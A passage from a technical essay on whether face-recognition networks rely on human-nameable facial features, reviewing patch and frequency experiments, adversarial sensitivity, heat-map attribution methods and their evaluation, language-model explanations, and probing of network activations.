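Real networks achieve something similar with much harder pictures. Ozturk and colleagues tested three recent networks on CFP-FP, the set of frontal and profile pairs, and their accuracy ranged from 99.16% to 99.27%. Hair and background contribute little to this accuracy. The network trained only on an upper corner of the crop, which did far better than chance on LFW, scored only 56% on CFP-FP, while a network trained only on the nose patch scored 92.5%.

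Ozturk and colleagues also tested whether similar patches appear at the same position in different photographs of the same person. Using the embeddings that RRFNet computes for its 33 patches, they matched each small patch in one photograph to the most similar patch in another. The best match was at the same position in 46% of cases on LFW and 20% on CFP-FP. Random matching would give about 3%, so positions still correspond to some extent even in profile pairs.

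When the team compared only patches at the same position, with a separate network for each position, accuracy on CFP-FP was 97.0%. RRFNet, which compares every patch with every other, reached about 99.2% with patches of the same size. The researchers thought RRFNet did better mainly because it can match patches across positions. The systems were also trained differently, which may explain part of the gap.

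These results rule out the idea that current networks of this accuracy compare exact pixels position by position. They do not rule out Turk's more plausible claim. In the example, the two numbers measured the darkness of the eyes and lips, but they could equally have measured an unnamed skin pattern that stays visible when the head turns. Training on many photographs of each person, including profiles, encourages a network to use anything that remains visible across those views.

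### Coarse shading and fine grain

If networks use patterns that people overlook, fine detail is an obvious place to look for them. Researchers separate coarse from fine detail by treating a picture as a sum of waves. For example, a row of four pixels with the values 113, 107, 93 and 87 is the sum of an average of 100, a slow wave of +10, +10, −10, −10, and a fast wave of +3, −3, +3, −3. Removing the fast wave leaves 110, 110, 90 and 90, a smoother version of the row. Removing the slow wave leaves 103, 97, 103 and 97, which keeps only the fine detail. A wave's spatial frequency is the number of times it repeats across the picture.

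Huber and Damer (2024), in *Beyond Spatial Explanations*, applied this to two 100-layer face networks. They removed one band of frequencies at a time from both photographs of a pair, and measured how much the similarity changed:

$$h_B = |s - s_B|$$

Here *s* is the cosine similarity of the original pair and *s<sub>B</sub>* is the similarity without band *B*. If a pair scored 0.70 as photographed and 0.45 without the band, the band's influence would be 0.25. To check the measure, they removed bands from the LFW pictures in order of influence, and the networks made errors sooner than with bands removed in random order.

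Huber and Damer introduced the method partly because networks can pick up high-frequency patterns that people don't perceive. Yet in the genuine pairs they show, frequencies from 1 to 28 had the most influence and those from 40 to 56 had little. The low frequencies mattered even more in pictures the researchers had blurred. In a crop of 112 pixels, each cycle of a wave that repeats 28 times is 4 pixels long, which is much smaller than eyes, noses and mouths or the distances between them.

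These results count against the idea that the networks depend mainly on very fine grain, but they don't show that the coarse patterns are the ones people use. Low frequencies include more than facial features, such as faint brightness gradients that hardly anyone would name. Photographs also contain much more contrast at low frequencies than at high ones, so removing a low band changes the picture more, and the published method doesn't correct for this. In addition, the frequencies come from a handful of example pairs.

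A follow-up suggests that the frequencies that matter may not be the same for everyone. In *Frequency Matters*, Huber, Boutros and Damer (2025) tested two published networks and five of their own on 24,000 pairs of faces, divided into African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian groups. They trained one of their networks on all four groups and each of the others on three. The important frequencies differed between the groups, and the differences grew when a network had been trained without one of them. The team ranked the groups within each frequency band and did not focus on how far apart they were, so the practical importance of the differences is uncertain. Some might come from lighting or picture quality rather than from the faces.

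Still, this kind of evidence covers patterns spread over the whole picture, which editing the eyes and mouth can't cover. Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition*, mention it as an argument that maps of important regions can miss part of what influences a face network. The main drawback of this evidence is the same as for black rectangles. Huber and colleagues acknowledge that a network that wasn't trained on pictures with missing frequencies may respond to them in unusual ways.

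Work on object recognition also suggests that unnoticed detail matters. People recognise objects from a band of frequencies about 1.5 octaves wide, according to *An increasingly efficient narrowband object-recognition channel along the ventral stream* (2026). An octave is a doubling of frequency, so the highest frequency in this band is about 2.8 times the lowest. Networks typically rely on about four octaves, a sixteenfold range, so they must be sensitive to some detail that people don't need. If face networks are similar, they probably use both the information that people use and information that people ignore.

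### Changes too small to see

The most striking evidence for Turk's side is that changing an image's pixels too slightly for people to notice can still change a network's answer dramatically. Many researchers have found this, and Ozturk and colleagues cite it as one reason such systems need better explanations. In face recognition, two photographs that matched before the alteration may not match afterwards, or the other way round.

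Random noise of the same strength usually has much less effect because most of its changes cancel out. A colour crop contains 37,632 numbers. Suppose that a tiny change to any one of them moves a score up or down by 0.001. Changes that all push the score in the same direction would move it by about 37.6, while changes in random directions would typically move it by around 0.2. A network that tolerates random noise may therefore still fail on a change designed for it.

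One explanation, proposed in *Adversarial examples are not bugs, they are features* (2019), is that networks learn patterns that help with the task but mean nothing to people. According to Huber and Damer's summary, Ilyas and colleagues also concluded in that paper that if a network depends on such patterns, no explanation of it can be both faithful and meaningful to people. If this is true of face networks, Hashmi's list of eyes, nose, chin and mouth would be incomplete at best.

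But sensitivity to invisible changes doesn't show that a network ignores facial features. A network might estimate the distance between the eyes from thousands of pixels, and carefully chosen tiny changes could distort that estimate without moving the eyes. Its score would then depend on eye distance in ordinary photographs, even though tiny changes could easily make the score wrong. Altered pictures also don't show how much a network depends on patterns people don't notice in unaltered photographs.

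To show that it does, an expert would have to remove a suspected pattern from ordinary photographs without visibly changing anyone's face, and find that the network then makes many more mistakes. As with masks, the expert would also have to rule out the size or unfamiliarity of the change as the cause. A large drop in accuracy under those conditions would support Turk, and would be compatible with the evidence that moving a mouth also changes the embedding.

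## Heat maps of important pixels

Researchers who test a network by hiding or moving a facial feature, such as the mouth, have to choose the feature in advance. An attribution map doesn't require that choice. It scores every pixel by its influence on the network's output, and software shows the scores as colours over the photograph, often with red for the highest. Two photographs with red patches over the eyes would be easy to present to a jury, but how much they would prove depends on how the software computed the scores, and the methods differ a lot.

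### Scores from a feature map

Grad-CAM, a widely used method from object recognition, starts from the network's last feature map, which in a typical face network has 7 × 7 positions. It combines the value *a* of each channel *c* at each position *k* with a gradient, which is the rate at which the similarity *s* would rise if that value rose slightly. For each channel, Grad-CAM averages the gradients over all 49 positions and uses the result as the channel's weight *w*:

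$$w_c = \frac{1}{49}\sum_k \frac{\partial s}{\partial a_c[k]}, \qquad e[k] = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_c w_c\, a_c[k]\Big)$$

The software then stretches the 49 scores *e* over the photograph. In a 112 × 112 pixel crop, each score covers a 16 × 16 pixel square, with smooth transitions between squares.

As Zhang and Günther point out, Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients assumes that the network also averages its feature map before the final step. Face networks usually don't, because their last layer has separate weights for every position. Suppose there are only two positions, an eye and the mouth, and one channel has the value 2 at both. The gradient is 3 at the eye and −1 at the mouth. The average gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM gives both positions a score of 2, although a higher value at the mouth would lower the similarity. An element-wise version multiplies each value by its own gradient, which gives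 6 for the eye and −2 for the mouth, and then sets the negative score to 0.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues used a similar element-wise method to make the maps for their black-pixel experiment. They took the gradients from layers near the input, because late feature maps can be too coarse. One of their networks has a late map with only 3 × 3 positions, which is too few to match scores to particular parts of a face with any confidence.

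### Scores for each pixel

Other methods follow the gradients all the way back to the pixels. Two of them, xSSAB and FGGB, first multiply the two embeddings entry by entry. If both embeddings have a length of 1, the products add up to the cosine similarity:

$$v_i = A_i B_i, \qquad s = \sum_i v_i$$

For the embeddings (1, 2, 2) and (2, 1, 2) from the earlier example, the products are 2/9, 2/9 and 4/9, and their sum is 8/9. Huber and Damer, who developed xSSAB with two colleagues, split the products into those above a threshold θ and those below it. The method averages each group and calculates how that average would change with each pixel. This produces one map of evidence for a match and another of evidence against it. FGGB, by Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi, computes a separate pixel map *e<sub>i</sub>* for each product and then combines them:

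$$e = \sum_i (v_i - \theta)\, e_i$$

With θ = 0.3, the three maps in the example get the weights −0.08, −0.08 and 0.14, so two of the three count against a match. With θ = 0.2, all three count in favour. Changing θ can therefore change the resulting map even when the photographs and the network stay the same. In Zhang and Günther's tests, FGGB's maps of dissimilar regions were largely empty, which they attribute to the choice of threshold.

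CorrRISE, by the same three researchers as FGGB, needs no gradients. It covers random patches of a photograph, records the similarity each time, and repeats this with many masks. A pixel's score is the correlation between its visibility and the similarity:

$$e(p) = \text{corr}_n\big(M_n(p),\ s_n\big)$$

Here *M<sub>n</sub>(p)* is 1 if mask *n* leaves pixel *p* visible and 0 if it hides it. Suppose the similarity is 0.7 and 0.6 with two masks that leave a pixel visible, and 0.3 and 0.4 with two that hide it. The pixel then gets a high score because the correlation is about 0.95. An expert could compute such a map without access to the weights, as long as the software outputs similarity scores. The drawback is that the network has to process very unnatural faces. Zhang and Günther used 500 masks per pair, each with ten black patches of 30 × 30 pixels. If the patches are placed uniformly at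 random in the crop, a pixel in the middle of the face is hidden about three quarters of the time.

Zhang and Günther's own method, FAME, looks for the changes to a photograph that most lower its similarity to the other one. Starting from the original picture *x*, it repeats the step

$$\bar{x} \leftarrow \bar{x} - \eta\,\frac{\nabla s}{\max|\nabla s|}$$

This step is repeated 500 times. The gradient ∇*s* contains the effect of every pixel value on the similarity, and η is one grey level. Each step changes the most influential value by one level and the others in proportion to their influence. The map is the total change |*x̄* − *x*|, converted to grey, blurred, and rescaled so that its highest score is 1.

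Günther and two other researchers originally designed this procedure in 2017 to fool networks. A FAME map therefore shows where changing the pixels most easily changes the network's answer, which is not necessarily where most of the original similarity came from. For example, if the eyes and the nose each contribute 0.3 to a score, but the nose's contribution falls twice as fast when its pixels change, FAME would mostly alter the nose.

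### Does a cell depend on the pixels beneath it?

Grad-CAM stretches its 49 scores over the photograph on the assumption that each position in the feature map depends on the pixels directly beneath it. Zhang and Günther tested this with FAME. For one position at a time, they changed the photograph to push all of that position's values towards zero and recorded which pixels had changed. The assumption failed in the deeper face networks, where the top row of the map drew on the middle of the face. Grad-CAM would put that row's scores on the forehead or hair, so a forehead coloured red on the heat map could get its score from the pixels of the eyes or nose.

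One clear counterexample refutes the assumption as a general rule. But Zhang and Günther did not measure how far the scores are displaced, so an expert can't use their result to correct a particular Grad-CAM map.

### Deletion and insertion

Researchers usually grade an attribution map by hiding or revealing pixels from most to least important, as ranked by the map, and measuring the similarity after each step. For a deletion score, they start with the full picture and hide pixels. The similarity falls quickly if the map has found pixels that matter. For an insertion score, they start with an empty picture and reveal pixels, so a good map makes the similarity rise quickly. Each score is the area under the resulting curve, so lower is better for deletion and higher is better for insertion.

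For example, suppose a pair has a similarity of 0.8, which falls to 0.2 when half of one picture is hidden and to 0 when all of it is. With straight lines between these points, the area is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.30. If the similarity is still 0.6 when a different map is used to hide half of the pixels, the area is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.50. The first map is better because its area is smaller.

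Zhang and Günther used the share of correct decisions instead of the similarity, and altered only one photograph in each pair. The table shows their results for frontal and profile pairs from CFP with a 101-layer network. The times are per pair, calculated from their total for 700 pairs.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Seconds per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 74.9 | 85.2 | 0.5 |
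| Grad-CAM, element-wise | 59.3 | 94.4 | 0.7 |
| FGGB | 58.7 | 90.9 | 13.7 |
| CorrRISE | 56.3 | 96.1 | 10.6 |
| FAME | 55.8 | 96.2 | 3.0 |

Ordinary Grad-CAM is clearly the worst, as expected from its two faulty assumptions. Replacing the average with element-wise gradients fixes only one of them, yet brings the insertion score within two points of FAME's. The other problem, the displacement of scores, therefore does not seem serious on average for these pictures. FAME and CorrRISE are almost equal here, but with the same network, CorrRISE had the better deletion score on surveillance pictures taken from a distance, so the choice between them depends on the pictures.

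The comparison does not include a map made without using the network, so nobody can tell how much of a score of 96.2 comes from the map and how much from the network's ability to recognise a partly visible face.

### The random map

Ozturk and colleagues included such a baseline, a random ranking of the pixels, and compared it with two methods for explaining an ArcFace network, xSSAB and xFace. Like CorrRISE, xFace hides parts of the picture and measures the effect. They used only genuine pairs and measured similarity rather than correct decisions, so these numbers cannot be compared with those in the previous table.

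| Ranking of pixels | Insertion, LFW | Deletion, LFW | Insertion, CFP-FP | Deletion, CFP-FP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.658 | 0.658 | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| xSSAB | 0.660 | 0.481 | 0.588 | 0.476 |
| xFace | 0.787 | 0.282 | 0.805 | 0.262 |

The random ranking has the same insertion and deletion scores because hiding a random 30% of the pixels is the same as revealing a random 70%. The two curves are therefore mirror images with equal areas. A useful map should have a higher insertion score and a lower deletion score than the random ranking.

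xSSAB is much better than chance on deletion, but on insertion it is no better than chance on LFW and slightly worse on CFP-FP. Hiding its top-ranked pixels lowers the similarity faster than hiding random pixels, but revealing them first doesn't restore it any faster. One possible reason is that xSSAB ranks scattered pixels highly. Black dots in sensitive places might disturb the network a great deal, while the same pixels revealed on an empty background would not form anything it could recognise. In that case, part of the good deletion score would come from the unnatural input.

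An expert in court would have some support for saying that hiding the pixels highlighted by an xSSAB map would lower the score. Saying that the network recognised the person from those pixels implies that they are sufficient for recognition, and on sufficiency the average xSSAB map did no better than a random ranking.

The xFace maps support both statements much better, but each map requires running the network 2,260 times. This took 61 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with about half a second for xSSAB. That is slow for a system that makes thousands of comparisons, but an expert in a lawsuit can easily wait a minute and would have no good reason to choose the weaker method for its speed.

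Even xFace is reliable only on average. Ozturk and colleagues found pairs for which its scores fell to chance. An expert who presents a map of one pair should therefore compare its deletion and insertion scores with those of several random maps for the same two photographs. The published averages also don't cover impostor pairs, such as the false match in a wrongful-arrest case, because the team scored only genuine pairs.

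RRFNet, the team's own network that adds up patch scores, had the best scores in the comparison. With small patches, it reached 0.822 on insertion and 0.199 on deletion on LFW. But these scores are for a different network, and the team gives no random baseline for it. They are therefore only weak evidence that its maps are better, and they don't help explain software that someone else has already built.

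A random ranking is also a fairly weak baseline. The central quarter of the crop is almost enough to recognise people, so a map that always ranked the centre first would probably beat a random ranking comfortably, without using any information about the network or the particular faces. Neither team included such a map, so a good score may show little more than that a method ranks the middle of the face highly.

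### Counting pixels on an eye

A more quantitative way to argue that a network uses the eyes is to count how many of the highest-ranked pixels fall on them. Borsukiewicz and colleagues used software to label 19 regions in their photographs, including each eye, the nose, hair, glasses and background. They then calculated each region's share of the pixels at different levels of importance. These are the results for a 50-layer network trained with a loss called CosFace:

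| Region | Top 0.01% of pixels | Top 1% | All pixels with a positive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left eye | 3.48% | 1.87% | 0.99% |
| Right eye | 3.14% | 1.78% | 0.96% |
| Nose | 33.24% | 20.17% | 10.95% |
| Face outside the named parts | 45.03% | 55.68% | 57.79% |

The left eye makes up 0.99% of the pixels with a positive score, and its share is about 3.5 times as large among the very highest-ranked pixels. The photograph also contains pixels with scores of zero, so the eye's share of the whole picture could be different. The ratio of 3.5 therefore doesn't measure how overrepresented the eye is compared with its size.

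The ratio also depends on how many pixels one counts. Among the top 1%, it is only 1.9. In a 112 × 112 crop, the top 0.01% is about one pixel, so the percentages at that threshold would roughly describe how often the hottest pixel falls on each region.

In the six ResNet networks, the left eye's share was 2.1 to 5.4 times as large among the top 0.01% as among all positive pixels. But in a network of another design, trained on a collection called VGGFace2, the share was 0.50% among the top 0.01%, 0.66% among the top 1%, and 0.59% overall, so an expert who had tested only this network would have found no sign that eyes are special.

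Even in the CosFace network, only about 7% of the top-ranked pixels fall on the eyes, compared with about 33% on the nose and 45% on skin outside any named part. These numbers support the claim that the eyes get more than their share of the highest scores, but not that the network recognises people mainly by their eyes.

A heat map's colour scale can hide pixels that have low scores individually but matter in total. In one photograph, Borsukiewicz and colleagues kept only pixels with at least half of the maximum score, and over 88% of them were on the nose. A more sensitive scale revealed thousands more across the face, with scores about a tenth of the maximum. Such weak pixels can easily matter more in total, since 2,000 pixels with a score of 0.1 add up to 200, while 100 pixels with a score of 1 add up to 100. By choosing different scales, two experts could present the same scores as evidence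 that a network relies on the nose or that it analyses the whole face.

The maps also vary from one photograph to the next. For one person, the nose's share of the top 1% ranged from 4% to 44%. The team also compared whole maps on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). Maps for different photographs of the same person scored between 0.20 and 0.57, while maps for photographs of different people scored between 0.04 and 0.13. The team concluded that networks focus on different regions for different people. That may be true, but they describe aligning each person's photographs only with one another, so some of the difference could come from faces being in different positions.

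### From a red eye to the use of an eye

Even if a map passes the deletion and insertion tests and its highest scores lie on the eyes, it shows only where the important pixels are, not which property of the eyes matters. In the eight-pixel program, for example, set A had weights (0, −1, 1, 0, 0, 1, −1, 0), and its output was −160 for close-set eyes and 160 for wide-set ones. A third set of weights, set C, is (0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0). Its output is 100 + 20 + 20 + 100 = 240 for close-set eyes and 20 + 100 + 100 + 20 = 240 for wide-set ones, so it ignores the spacing. Set C responds to how dark the eyes are. If their brightness rises from 20 to 60, the output rises to 320.

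A map that shows the size of each pixel's influence, but not its direction, is identical for sets A and C. It gives a score of 1 to the four pixels where an eye may fall and 0 to the others, so it doesn't show that set A measures the distance between the eyes and set C doesn't. FAME's maps also omit direction, because the method takes the absolute value of each change. Keeping the signs would distinguish these two sets, but in a real network the signs at thousands of pixels rarely correspond to a property that a person could name.

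Heat maps can still provide evidence against a claim that a program relies on a particular feature. With set B, which multiplied the two pixels on the bridge of the nose by 10 and −10, the map would be blank over the eyes. For a program this simple, a blank area proves that the eyes have no effect. In a real network it would be weaker evidence, because a gradient describes only small changes and may miss the effect of an eye if the network can use another part of the face instead.

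#### Neat regions from blurred dots

The heat maps that people find convincing usually show smooth patches rather than scattered dots, but the software often creates this smoothness by blurring the map at the end. FAME applies a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 7.7 pixels, which turns a single high-scoring pixel into a spot about 18 pixels wide at half its peak value. That is roughly half the distance between the eye centres in the usual face crop.

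Blurring can even move the hottest point. Suppose only two pixels have a score, one on each side of the bridge of the nose and 14 pixels apart. After the blur, each has a value of 1.19, because it gets a little from the other. The point halfway between them gets 0.66 from each, or 1.32 in total. The finished map is therefore hottest on the bridge of the nose, where the original score was zero.

Zhang and Günther compared heat maps of one photograph at several strengths of blur. With little blur, the map was noisy but strongest around the tip of the nose and the mouth. With moderate blur, it showed coherent areas around the nose, mouth and cheeks. With the strongest blur, it highlighted almost the whole face. They concluded that blur removes noise without changing the basic structure, and the example supports this for moderate strengths. But anyone who argues from the outline of a highlighted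 area should also show the unblurred map.

#### Maps that survive random weights

Some methods produce convincing maps even for a network that has learned nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the trained weights of object-recognition networks with random ones, layer by layer, and recomputed the maps. The network could no longer recognise anything, so a map that explains its decisions should have changed completely. The maps from some methods, including Guided Backpropagation, hardly changed, because these methods mostly trace edges in the picture. Grad-CAM passed the test.

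Some of the strongest edges in a face are at the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips, so a method that traces edges will highlight the features Hashmi named, whatever the network does. The element-wise methods are somewhat suspect for a related reason. They multiply the gradient by the value in the feature map, and in early layers that value is high wherever the picture has a strong local pattern, such as the rim of an iris.

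An old test of a heat map is to scramble the network's weights and check whether the map changes. An expert could run it in minutes. If a map of Facebook's network had looked the same after scrambling, it would have been no evidence of what the network had learned. Zhang and Günther mention the problem but don't describe this check for FAME. A map that passes could still misrepresent how the network decides, because passing only requires the map to depend on the weights in some way. Ozturk and colleagues mention a similar warning sign from earlier research, which found that methods often produce much the same map for correct and incorrect decisions.

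#### Choosing the method that looks right

Researchers also judge maps by whether they look sensible. Zhang and Günther prefer FAME's maps of profile pairs partly because they fit their intuition better than CorrRISE's maps, which highlight the forehead and background. They call it incorrect to highlight background that does not influence the embedding. That is true by definition, but whether a given piece of background influences the embedding has to be tested. The experiments with single patches showed that even an upper corner of the crop can contain some information about identity.

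If researchers keep the methods that highlight eyes and noses and discard the rest, the remaining maps aren't independent evidence that networks rely on eyes and noses. A better check uses pictures where part of the right answer is known. If a scarf covers the mouth in one photograph, for instance, the mouth can't be a reason for its similarity to another. In the examples Zhang and Günther show, FAME's map of similar regions leaves out the covered mouth and mainly highlights the eyes and forehead. This is modest evidence for FAME that doesn't depend on anyone's idea of which features a network should use.

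### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Even a method that passes all these checks may be unable to predict how a network responds when a feature changes, which is what matters here. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some popular methods can do no better than random guessing at this task. The result covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the network's output for this input and its output for a baseline, such as an average face. It is linear if, when one network's output is the sum of two others', the scores for that network are the sums of the scores for the other two. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the best-known methods, have both properties.

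The main idea is easy to see with a single feature. Suppose the baseline face has its eyes 36 pixels apart and the face in the photograph has them 40 pixels apart, and that two networks respond to the distance like this:

| Distance between the eyes | Similarity, network 1 | Similarity, network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 36 pixels (baseline) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 38 pixels | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 40 pixels (photograph) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
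| 42 pixels | 0.8 | 0.6 |

A complete method must give the eye distance a score of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 in both networks. But moving the eyes slightly further apart raises the similarity in the first network and lowers it in the second. Someone who knew only the score could not tell which would happen. The theorem applies to neural networks because they are flexible enough to behave either way.

The theorem shows that these methods can fail, but not how often they do. If trained networks mostly respond in a steady way, like the first network, the scores will often be a good guide. This is a reasonable hope, but it is an assumption about the particular network, and one can't confirm it from the map alone. The score of 0.2 correctly measures how this face compares with the baseline, but an expert can't use it to determine whether the network would respond to a change in the eyes.

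The theorem doesn't apply directly to the face maps discussed above, because their scores aren't designed to add up to a difference from a baseline, and several of the methods rescale them. Gradients are correct for small changes because they measure the slope at 40 pixels, but that slope doesn't determine the similarity at 36. A map of gradients therefore avoids this impossibility result but isn't a reliable guide to larger changes, such as the difference between two people's faces.

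Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then running the model repeatedly on suitable inputs. In the example, a single run that computes the similarity at 42 pixels answers the question. For Facebook's software, it would have meant moving the eyes in a photograph and computing the signature again. A map can help by suggesting where to make such changes when nobody knows where to start.

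### Explanations in words

Vision-language models, which take images as input and produce text, can now compare two faces and give reasons. Estrada-Real and colleagues had four of these models compare pairs of faces from LFW and give a similarity score and a written justification for each pair. In their example, Gemma gave a score of 0.55 and cited oval faces, high cheekbones and nasal bridges of similar width. These reasons seem to support Hashmi directly, since each is a feature that people can name.

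But the instructions had recommended looking at the eyebrows, eyes, nose, mouth, chin, jawline and cheekbones, and ignoring clothes and background. A justification that mentions cheekbones may only show that the model followed the instructions. Even without such instructions, a model that learned to write from human descriptions of faces would presumably use the same words.

The text is even less informative about a separate face-recognition network. In the same experiment, dedicated networks such as AdaFace received aligned crops of 112 × 112 pixels, while the language models received the original 250 × 250 pictures. A language model could therefore mention a hairstyle or an ear that lies outside the crop and can't have affected the network. The language model also has no access to the network's weights or activations, so its written reasons would stay the same if someone replaced the network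 with another that accepted the same pairs.

Giving the language model the network's result doesn't solve the problem. According to Estrada-Real and colleagues, earlier researchers gave language models the scores and decisions from a face-recognition system. The models became more accurate, but they also referred to facial attributes that nobody could verify or that weren't there. A model told that the answer is "match" can write a plausible case for it without any information about how the network reached that answer. A model called VerLM comes closer to solving the problem, because its descriptions seem consistent with the face embeddings. But VerLM learned from descriptions written by another language model, and VerLM's developers did not analyse how often it invents details.

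Estrada-Real and colleagues report that their best combination of language models recognised faces more accurately than the dedicated networks. That may be a reason to use it for recognising people, but it doesn't make its explanations a description of how another system works. They also stress that an explanation may not reflect how even the model that produced it reached its decision.

To use a written explanation as evidence about a matcher, an expert would have to derive a prediction from it and test that prediction on the matcher. If the explanation is that two faces match because their noses are equally wide, the expert can widen one nose and recompute the similarity, using an equally large change elsewhere on the face as a control. The change in similarity is then the evidence, and it would be just as good if the expert had thought of testing the nose without the explanation.

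## Testing the network's internal representation for facial features

Widening a nose in a photograph and recomputing the similarity shows only how the network's output changes. An expert with access to the activations (the values that the network's units take for a given photograph) can also check whether the network represents the width of the nose. The usual tool is a probe, a small model that predicts a property of the face from those values.

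### How a probe works

The researcher first freezes the network so that its weights no longer change, runs it on several thousand photographs, and saves the activations of one layer. Each photograph also needs a correct answer, such as the height of the nose tip in pixels. The researcher then fits a linear probe:

$$\hat{y} = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_nh_n + c$$

Here *h* stands for the activations, and fitting the probe means choosing the weights *w* and the constant *c* that make the predictions ŷ as close as possible to the correct answers. For a yes-or-no property, a ŷ above a cut-off counts as a yes. The researcher then tests the probe on people who were not in its training photographs.

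In the earlier example of two units that jointly encode the eye distance, a linear probe would give each unit a weight of ½.

Researchers keep probes simple because a large enough probe could work out the width of a nose from the raw pixels. Its success on a network's activations would therefore be weak evidence of what the network had computed.

### What probes have found

The most detailed early results come from Diniz and Schwartz's *Face Attributes as Cues for Deep Face Recognition Understanding* (2021). They trained a 50-layer ResNet six times to identify people, then probed every convolutional layer for 40 yes-or-no attributes that annotators had assigned to celebrity photographs. Each probe reduced a layer's output to eight weighted sums and applied a simple classifier to them. For comparison, they retrained the same networks to predict the attributes directly.

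| Attribute | Probe on the best layer | Network trained for attributes | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 97.7% | 98.2% | 0.5 |
| Eyeglasses | 98.3% | 99.5% | 1.2 |
| Hat | 97.5% | 98.9% | 1.4 |
| High cheekbones | 83.6% | 86.2% | 2.6 |
| Big nose | 72.6% | 83.9% | 11.3 |
| Pointy nose | 65.3% | 76.6% | 11.3 |
| Oval face | 60.4% | 73.7% | 13.3 |
| Narrow eyes | 71.3% | 85.6% | 14.3 |
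| Average of all 40 | 83.1% | 90.2% | 7.1 |

Diniz and Schwartz emphasise that the probes came within 3 points of the specially trained networks, but this is true only of the attributes the probes predicted best. The shapes of the nose and eyes, which matter most for Hashmi's claim, are among the attributes the probes predicted worst.

Part of the gap may come from how the probes were trained and tested. They learned from equal numbers of faces with and without each attribute, while the specially trained networks learned all 40 attributes at once, so their examples were probably not balanced. If only one test face in seven had narrow eyes, a system that always answered no would be right 86% of the time. A probe trained on a set where half the faces had narrow eyes would answer yes too often and score lower, even if it was better at telling narrow eyes from other eyes.

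*How are attributes expressed in face DCNNs?* (Dhar, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) estimates how much information two networks' activations contain about a person's age, sex and yaw (how far the head is turned to the side), at different layers and stages of training. This measure, called expressivity, is higher the more the activations reduce uncertainty about the attribute. In the embedding, age scored highest, then sex, then yaw. Expressivity for all three peaked early in training and then declined, fastest for yaw. The faster decline for yaw makes sense because a network that has to match frontal and profile views benefits from ignoring the angle of the head.

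The amount of yaw information lost depends on the measure. Between the last pooling layer and the embedding of one network, expressivity fell from 1.23 to 0.59, but the error of a linear probe rose only from 11.57 to 11.65 degrees. The ranking of the attributes is also uncertain. Dhar and colleagues noted that age varies more than the other attributes, which can raise its score, and that many people's photographs came from a short period, so age partly identifies the person.

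More recent work goes beyond testing one attribute at a time. *Unmasking Face Embeddings* (2026) fits a single linear map from face embeddings to the embeddings of a general-purpose model that links images and text, which makes it possible to search a collection of face embeddings using free-text descriptions. Randomly transformed embeddings gave results no better than chance, so the information must come from the face embeddings. However, a successful search may depend on sex, age or hair rather than on specific facial features such as nose shape. Much of this research is about privacy and tends to focus on such broad attributes. *FaceLinkGen* (2026), for example, uses a small probe to predict age, gender and race.

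Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues (2025), in *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models*, measured distances between embeddings instead of training probes, using photographs of 1,965 celebrities and five recognition networks. For each of 40 attributes, they compared the distances for pairs of different people who shared the attribute with the distances for pairs who didn't. The distances differed for a large majority of the attributes. The more an attribute varied between photographs of the same person, the less it tended to influence the distances (rank correlations between −0.57 and −0.66).

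This is somewhat closer to evidence that the network uses facial features, because recognition systems compare people by these same distances. But Leroy and colleagues compared different people rather than changing one attribute of a face, so moustaches might seem to influence the distances only because the people who have them are men.

### The trap in probing for landmarks

One could test whether a network represents the geometry of a face by probing it for the positions of landmarks such as the nose tip. Neither Diniz and Schwartz nor Dhar and colleagues did this. No such study of a recognition network seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, although older ones may exist.

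On aligned photographs, a probe can locate the nose tip accurately without using the network's activations, because alignment puts every face's nose tip near the same position. If that position is 72 pixels from the top of a 112-pixel crop, and five people's nose tips are between 70 and 74 pixels from the top, a probe that always answers 72 will be off by at most 2 pixels.

| Actual position | Probe that always answers 72 | Probe that reads the activations |
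|---|---|---|
| 70 | 72 | 71 |
| 71 | 72 | 71 |
| 72 | 72 | 72 |
| 73 | 72 | 73 |
| 74 | 72 | 73 |
| Average error | 1.2 pixels | 0.4 pixels |

An average error of 1.2 pixels is about 1% of the height of the crop, so the useless probe seems to be 99% accurate. The remedy is to predict each person's deviation from the standard position, here −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 pixels, and to report how much of the variation the probe explains:

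$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2}$$

The denominator is the sum of the squared differences between the actual values *y* and their average, which is 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10. The squared errors of the probe that always predicts the average also add up to 10, so its R² is 0. The other probe's squared errors add up to 2, so its R² is 0.8.

Unaligned photographs also help identify the useless probe, because the nose tip can be almost anywhere in them. But if a whole face is 20 pixels lower in the picture, so is its nose, and a probe could predict most of the variation in the nose's position from the face's position alone. Most recognition networks were also trained on aligned faces and may process unaligned ones abnormally.

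Predicting deviations is therefore the better remedy, preferably with frontal photographs. When the head turns, the nose tip moves from its standard position, so a probe might detect the angle of the head instead of the person's proportions. Averaging the deviations over several photographs of each person would also reduce the effects of expression and errors in locating the landmarks.

The yaw error of 11.65 degrees above is also hard to judge, because Dhar and colleagues' tables don't include the error of a probe that always predicts the average angle.

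### Probes that recognise the person

A probe can also succeed by memorising. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in language models. They assigned each word a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a second probe to predict these labels. Since the labels mean nothing, the second probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

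$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

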